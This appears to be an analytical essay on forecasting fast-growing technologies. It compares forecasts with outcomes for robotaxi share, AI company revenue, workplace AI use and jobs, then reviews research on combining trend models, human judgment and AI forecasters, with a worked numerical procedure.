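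By 2025 forecasters had a record of growth to work from. *Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025) reports that Waymo's paid weekly trips rose from 50,000 in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. In the summer of 2025, the expert panel LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the medians for 2030. The growth rates are calculated from the 0.27% baseline.

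| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 | Average yearly growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Mayland | 2.2% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% | 105% |
| Median member of the public | – | 12% | 88% |
| Median superforecaster | – | 8% | 76% |

Mayland, the superforecaster who almost ruled out a Millennium Prize solution by 2027, told the Forecasting Research Institute that he simply doubled the share every year. Starting from 0.27%, that gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He also considered regulation, factory capacity and the money needed to build a fleet. These concerns didn't lower his forecast below a yearly doubling, but they kept him from following the experts, whose forecast of 7.3% for 2027 means the share triples every year. The experts expected growth to slow to about 40% a year after that, so the two forecasts are close by 2030.

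Mayland also noted that a single year without growth would cut his 2030 forecast sharply, to 8.6%, close to the superforecasters' median and to the 8% that Goldman Sachs projects for that year. *Self-Driving Cars Gain Momentum in US* (Brinley, 2024) describes such a slowdown in 2022 and 2023.

We can roughly estimate the share since then from ride counts. Safe Self Drive's *Autonomous Vehicle News Desk*, an anonymous tracking site, relays Waymo's statement that its yearly volume more than tripled to 15 million rides in 2025. That is an average of about 288,000 a week, only 15% more than in April. If weekly rides grew at a steady rate, they rose by 80% to 90% between January and December, and the share would have been about 0.5% at the end of 2025. That is close to Mayland's path and below the 0.8% on the experts' path. But if rides were flat over the summer and then grew quickly, the same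 figures would fit a higher share.

Judged by the steady-growth estimate, Mayland was right to assume much slower growth than Waymo's recent pace, with trips up fivefold in 11 months. His forecast was a damped trend, far from a no-change forecast of 0.27%.

Hardware and rules are the main reasons to expect slower growth. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) reports that robotaxi companies operate only inside areas they have prepared and pay high fixed costs for vehicles and digital infrastructure. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) expects large numbers of robotaxis in only 40 to 80 cities by 2035. S&P Global Mobility (2025) notes that accidents can undermine public trust, and forecasts that autonomous vehicles will make up about 0.5% of US light-vehicle sales in 2035. Industry leaders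 surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* reported longer adoption timelines.

Regulation hinders a first launch less than nationwide service, because a company can start where the rules are lightest. In May 2026 a forecaster at FutureSearch gave 1 October as the median date for the first paid ride in Waymo's new Ojai vehicle, because there were signs that the schedule was slipping. The ride took place on 29 July in Phoenix, because Arizona lets companies charge fares without getting permission first.

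These obstacles don't prevent exponential growth in the early years. Experience and income from one city help a company open the next, and vehicles usually get cheaper as factories make more of them. At 0.5% of all trips, robotaxis are also far from filling the market, so even logistic growth would look exponential. Goldman Sachs (2026) forecasts that the world's robotaxi fleet will grow from about 7,000 vehicles in 2025 to about 6 million in 2035, almost doubling every year. A forecaster can therefore believe that driverless cars will take decades to replace human drivers and still expect their share to double next year.

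### AI companies' revenue

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. A company that earned $2 billion last month has a run rate of $24 billion. The table compares the forecasts with reported run rates. Todd reports the last two forecasts.

| Forecast | Amount | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
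| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: the leading company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

The survey's participants expected fast AI progress, yet their median revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure. The organisers had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, while actual revenue grew 4.8-fold from Epoch AI's figure. In proportional terms, the outdated starting figure and the underestimated growth rate each account for about half of the error.

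Forecasters who could keep updating did much better. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) covered the same total and stayed open until the end of 2025. Its 13 forecasters estimated $29.9 billion, though they may have reached that figure late in the year, when the result was easier to predict.

The superforecasters' $90 billion was too low, but it was not a status-quo forecast, since it was three times the combined run rate of $30 billion at the end of 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' revenue grew about threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025, so the superforecasters in effect expected growth to return to its 2024 rate. That was a reasonable guess, since technology companies with revenue above $1 billion rarely even double it in a year.

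The companies' own forecasts were no bolder. OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for growth of about 2.2 times in 2026 and Anthropic for four times or less, according to another Epoch AI analysis. Applied to their run rates at the end of 2025, those growth rates give a combined total of at most about $82 billion. Companies tend to set budgets they can beat, so these figures may understate what managers expected. But even their "optimistically projected" revenue was a combined $85 billion by 2027, The Information reports. If insiders also underestimated growth, tournament habits can't be the whole explanation.

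*AI 2027* is also hard to fit into a simple division between capability and adoption. It overestimated how fast benchmark scores and most other indicators would rise in 2025, but its forecast of the leading company's revenue in September 2026 was more than 40% too low.

The run rates come from company statements and press reports, and nobody has audited them. When a customer buys AI through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its share. You and Bye warn that this makes Anthropic's revenue look larger by comparison.

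Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 allows a partial check. The company had revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. American rules require an audit of the yearly figures in such a filing, but not of the half-year ones. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) notes that the company left the run-rate figure blank and gave revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter. That is an annual rate of $46 billion, averaged over three months of rapid growth, so it is consistent with a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July.

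*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a first-half operating loss of $693 million, or 4% of revenue, compared with 184% a year earlier. The loss in the headline was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that reflects the company's higher valuation, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic was buying its growth by selling below cost.

Revenue can grow much faster than the number of users because existing customers can buy more without waiting for new hardware. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. The number paying at least $100,000 a year also rose, from more than 950 to more than 11,900.

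Revenue growth shows signs of slowing. You and Bye estimate that the two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 but took about four months to double again. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up. Todd forecast $225 billion for the end of 2026, which would require revenue to more than double after August, and he admits that this may be too optimistic. The superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion can now be right only if revenue falls.

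Forecasts of AI investment also look low, though the questions are still open. The median LEAP expert expected private AI investment worldwide to reach $260 billion in 2030, double the 2024 figure. By June 2026, Anthropic alone held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, slightly more than all private AI investment worldwide in 2024. Investment could still fall before 2030, and money companies raise on the stock market may not count.

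### AI at work

LEAP's experts forecast almost no change in AI use at work for 2025. A survey-based estimate put the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI at 4.1% in November 2024. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the median expert forecast 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Todd puts the actual 2025 figure at 5.7%.

The experts expected the share to grow by an average of 35% a year from 2025 to 2030. If it grows at that rate from 5.7% instead of 4%, it will reach about 26% in 2030. Part of the problem was the starting figure, as with the cost of the largest AI training run. But this is only one result, and two survey estimates are a poor basis for a growth rate. Hours are also a loose measure, because an hour counts as assisted whether AI transformed the work or only corrected an email.

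The US Census Bureau's regular business survey found that 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025, so the share doubled roughly every 16 months. The Bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, which raised the reported share, so newer figures aren't comparable with these.

Firms often need to change how they work before a new technology makes them more productive. Economists call spending on these changes complementary investment. American factories could buy electricity from the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around a separate motor for each machine. With AI, firms may have to reorganise their data, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A worker can use a chatbot without any of these changes, which may explain why individual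 use has spread before large changes in output.

### Output and jobs

Forecasts of little change have been most accurate for the economy as a whole. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, while government agencies and private forecasters typically predict about 2%.

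On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by then, they forecast economic growth of only 3.5% a year, citing historical base rates, adoption lags, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, points out that the superforecasters, of whom there were only 38, leaned more towards slow AI progress than the other groups did.

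The evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. Other studies found little effect on the economy as a whole. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected.

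Forecasters also overestimated the public's reaction. Participants in the AI 2025 survey predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4% when the survey began.

The good record on output may not last, because a small industry can grow very quickly without visibly changing the total. A combined run rate of $105 billion is about 0.1% of the world economy. If it tripled every year and replaced no other spending, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to world output in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. A forecast of no unusual growth would look fine for two years and fail badly in the third. The real effect would be smaller, because AI replaces some existing spending. You and Bye calculate that tripling every year would take AI revenue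 to the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but they conclude that within those six years either growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the whole economy.

According to JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting*, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee expected Anthropic's revenue to reach $15 billion in 2026, a figure the company passed by the end of June. He also gave a 90% chance that US economic growth would stay below 3.5% that year. Both forecasts are consistent with the view that cautious forecasts do better on economic output than on revenue, though the year's growth figure is not yet known.

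Other job forecasts won't be resolved for years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median LEAP expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while the past trend would give 6.8%. The two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the trend, disagree again, and the experts are closer to no change. They also expect recent graduates and other beginners to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies until 2040, according to a later report by the Forecasting Research Institute. That share was 15% in 2023, so a no-change forecast depends heavily on the year it starts from.

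Very few of these questions have closed. The revenue forecasts missed by wide margins, but they all depend on the same two or three companies, so they amount to little more than one case. The forecasts of work hours for 2025 and of public concern have also closed, and they missed in opposite directions. The questions on robotaxi share, investment and economic growth are still open, and Karger and colleagues asked only about 2030 and 2050. The 2027 questions about robotaxis and AI-assisted work will be the next substantial test.

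## Combining trend models with human judgment

When a fitted trend and a panel's opinion differ, as they do on white-collar employment, a forecaster can average the two, let people adjust the trend, or show people the trend before they answer. Researchers have tested each of these methods, mostly on product sales and world politics.

### Averaging a model and a person

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, compared simple statistical models with managers' intuition in five business forecasting situations. A combination of the two beat either one alone in all five. On average, its R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain, was 0.09, or 16%, higher than that of the better one alone. They also assessed a rule of thumb that weights the two equally, "50% model + 50% manager".

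Averaging helps when the two sources make different errors. Suppose each has errors with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the average's error is then

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With unrelated errors, the typical error falls by 29%. With a correlation of 0.8 it falls by only 5%.

The formula assumes that neither source is consistently too high or too low. An average lies between the two forecasts, so it works well if the trend forecast is too high and the human forecast is too low. If both are too low, the average is less accurate than the higher forecast.

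### Letting people adjust the model

Many companies forecast sales with software and then let their staff adjust the forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

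According to an earlier working paper from the project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), three of the companies were manufacturers that forecast a month ahead, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast a week ahead.

| Adjustment | Median error before | Median error after | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28.3% |
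| Retailer, upward | 21.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% | 20.9% | 20.5% |

The retailer's staff did no better than chance when they raised forecasts. The researchers think the staff were confusing the demand they expected with the stock they wanted. The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but raised the mean error from 29% to 40%, because a few were far too large. Staff often adjusted forecasts because of sales promotions, and they were too optimistic. An expert who raises a technology forecast because a company has announced a new plant could also be too optimistic, as forecasters probably were about direct air capture.

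Manual adjustments to the forecasts helped most when they went in the same direction as the latest change in sales. They reduced the median error by 6 percentage points when sales had just risen and by 12 when sales had just fallen. Adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. This is weak evidence about technology because the forecasts were for only one period ahead, but it doesn't support trimming a trend by hand.

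Fildes and colleagues also tried the 50% rule on data they had held back. The staff had already seen the software's forecast, so averaging it with their own forecast halved every adjustment. Among the manufacturers, this reduced the mean error from 42.5% to 38.1% for upward adjustments, but raised it from 29.8% to 49.3% for downward ones. A statistical model that learned separate weights for upward and downward adjustments from each company's past results did better on both, with errors of 32.9% and 28.6%.

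### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

After its tournament on world politics, IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether people and statistical models forecast better together. In a trial from April to November 2019, 1,085 people answered 398 questions on politics, disease, economics and science. Most or all of them came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 45% of the questions were based on a data series, such as an exchange rate or an oil price.

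One competing team built a system called SAGE, which found the data and fitted standard time-series models to it. The rules barred the team from choosing or tuning a model by hand for each question. The team randomly assigned its 547 participants to three groups. One group saw charts of past data, another also saw a model's forecast, and the third saw both and could change the model's settings. Another 538 people worked on a separate platform, without charts or models.

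SAGE's best combined forecast had an average Brier score of 0.307 on the 0-to-2 scale, 10% better than the 0.340 of the best forecast from the separate platform. But the models may have contributed little to this advantage, because SAGE's forecast also included the predictions of the people on the other platform, so it drew on about twice as many people. The researchers later found that weighting the other platform's own forecasts better would have produced 31% of the advantage, and that adding SAGE's participants brought this to 97%. Including the models' forecasts directly in the average added the last 3%.

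The human forecasts already partly reflected the models, because some participants had seen the models' forecasts. On questions that the team's strongest model covered, the combined forecast of people who saw model forecasts was 6% better than that of people who didn't. Adding the model to the average improved the score by another 2% to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Access to the models helped only the more skilled participants.

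The models were more useful when there were fewer human forecasters. When the researchers deleted some participants at random, the average that included models lost less accuracy than the average without them. Models and people also tended to do well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. The best model was an average of two simple ones. Most of the bad model forecasts came from faulty data.

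People also paid little attention to the models, as Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) found in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, using questions from 2018. They described each forecast y as a mixture of the person's own view x and the model's forecast m:

y = αx + (1 − α)m

The researchers couldn't observe people's prior views, so they estimated those views from a group that had seen only past data. On average, people gave their prior views a weight (α) of 0.86 and the model a weight of 0.14. They trusted the model more when it agreed with them. The more accurate half of the forecasters relied on it more, especially on questions where it was outperforming most people.

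If the same weights applied on a logarithmic scale, someone who forecast 10 in the running example and then saw a trend forecast of 160 would move to about 15. Showing people the trend forecast would therefore remove little of the underestimate.

The competition's results suggest that simple models can match the average person, and that the two make different errors. But they don't show how much weight a model deserves when forecasting a technology measure that doubles every few months, because the questions stayed open for an average of 87 days and most of the series went up and down, as exchange rates do.

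### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now replace some of the people when trend models are combined with human judgment. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that compares these systems with superforecasters, using two kinds of questions. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the others from databases of prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. A generated question might ask whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, which can be from a week to ten years away.

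In 2024 superforecasters clearly beat all 17 of the language models tested. By July 2026 the best systems were roughly level with them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the best system was more accurate than the superforecasters and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.41).

AI forecasting systems suit questions with a data series because they can work through past data much faster than a person. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of the author's research in half an hour. The model can also support almost every part of a forecast with explicit base rates.

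The market questions are a weaker test. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether forecasters on the leaderboard had beaten the market price that the benchmark gave them. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 tested had scored worse than the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for multiple comparisons, though the best system and the superforecasters' median came close. A system can therefore score well on these questions by copying the price. The original rules also encouraged copying by scoring unresolved market questions against the crowd's latest forecast.

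These figures give some support to Good Judgment's complaint that reports of such AI results leave out nuance. The problem doesn't arise with the data questions, because they have no price to copy.

Other contests also show a small gap. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so it matters which forecasters go into the average.

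An AI system that matches superforecasters on ForecastBench may also share their errors. If it relies on the same base rates, it could forecast fast-growing technologies too low. The benchmark would hardly reveal this, because few economic statistics or protest counts double every few months. Success on one kind of question also doesn't guarantee success on another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

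One advantage of AI systems is that developers can rerun them on past questions with only the data available at the time, as Hindustan Times reports in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That could produce a long record for learning weights, and people cannot provide such a record. But a language model may have read about the outcome in its training text, and Karger, Chen and colleagues warn that the stated end dates of training data can be wrong.

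### A procedure for technology forecasts

No published study seems to have tested any of these combinations on fast-growing technology series. The closest work, by Meng and colleagues on energy costs, compared fitted trends with expert estimates instead of combining them. Both usually overestimated costs, so their average would have as well. The 2022 tournament scored its trend rule and its participants separately.

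The following procedure therefore combines steps that researchers have tested separately, mostly on other data. Suppose a quantity stands at 10. Its growth in each of the past ten years, measured in doublings, was 1.0, 0.6, 1.2, 0.8, 1.4, 1.0, 0.6, 1.4, 1.8 and 1.2. The forecaster wants to estimate the probability that it will reach 40 within two years, which would take two doublings.

For a quantity like this one, she works in logarithms. For a benchmark score p with a maximum of 100%, she would use the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which turns a logistic curve with that ceiling into a straight line. On this scale, a rise from 20% to 50% is the same size as a rise from 50% to 80%, and another step of that size reaches 94%.

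The forecaster fits the trend to three periods and finds 1.1 doublings a year over the whole record, 1.25 over the last four years and 1.5 over the last two. Over the next two years, these rates would take the quantity to 46, 57 and 80. She has no evidence that one period forecasts better than another, so she averages the three rates, which gives 2.57 doublings over the two years and a forecast of 59.

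She bases the error bars on past errors. She repeats the calculation as if she were at the end of each year from the fourth to the eighth, using only the data available by then. Actual growth over the following two years differed from these forecasts by +0.5, −0.5, −0.2, +1.4 and +0.9 doublings. The typical error, the square root of the average squared error, is 0.8. Five overlapping tests are very few, so she widens this to 1, and would widen it further if similar technologies had produced larger errors. With a bell curve centred on 2.57 doublings and a typical error of 1, the chance of at least two doublings is 71%.

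Growth never stopped during these ten years, so her error bars leave out the risk of a halt. She gives a 20% chance that growth will stop too soon to reach 40, which lowers the forecast from 71% to 57%. The 20% is her least certain figure, because nobody has counted how often such trends stop. With a 10% chance of a halt the forecast would be 64%, and with 40% it would be 43%. If she expected a gradual slowdown instead, she would use a damped trend.

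**Combine with people's forecasts.** Suppose a group of forecasters gives the quantity a 20% chance of reaching 40 and a 2% chance of reaching 80. By the same method, the model gives 57% and 27%. The weight she puts on the model determines the answer:

| Weight on the model | Chance of reaching 40 | Chance of reaching 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 20% |
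| 1 | 57% | 27% |

Even a weight of a quarter quadruples the probability of reaching 80.

She can learn the weight from resolved questions. If m is the model's probability for a question, h the group's, and o the outcome (1 or 0), the weight that would have produced the best Brier score is

w = Σ(m − h)(o − h) / Σ(m − h)²

Suppose she has 20 resolved questions about similar technologies, and on each one the model gave 60% and the group 20%. If ten of the events happened, the formula gives the model a weight of 0.75. If eight happened, it gives 0.5. A difference of two outcomes therefore moves her answer for 40 from 48% to 39%. With so little evidence, she would do better to start from equal weights and move only part of the way towards the calculated weight. A weight halfway between 0.5 and 0.75 gives an answer of 43%.

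Weights learned on other subjects could mislead her. SAGE's best method gave a model as much weight as eight average people on questions with a data series. In a group of 32 people, the model's weight would be 0.2, and her answer for 40 would be 27%.

The method of averaging matters, especially for low probabilities. With equal weights, the ordinary average of 2% and 27% is 14.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives 8%. A forecaster can score both methods on her resolved questions, though 20 questions will rarely be enough to show which is better.
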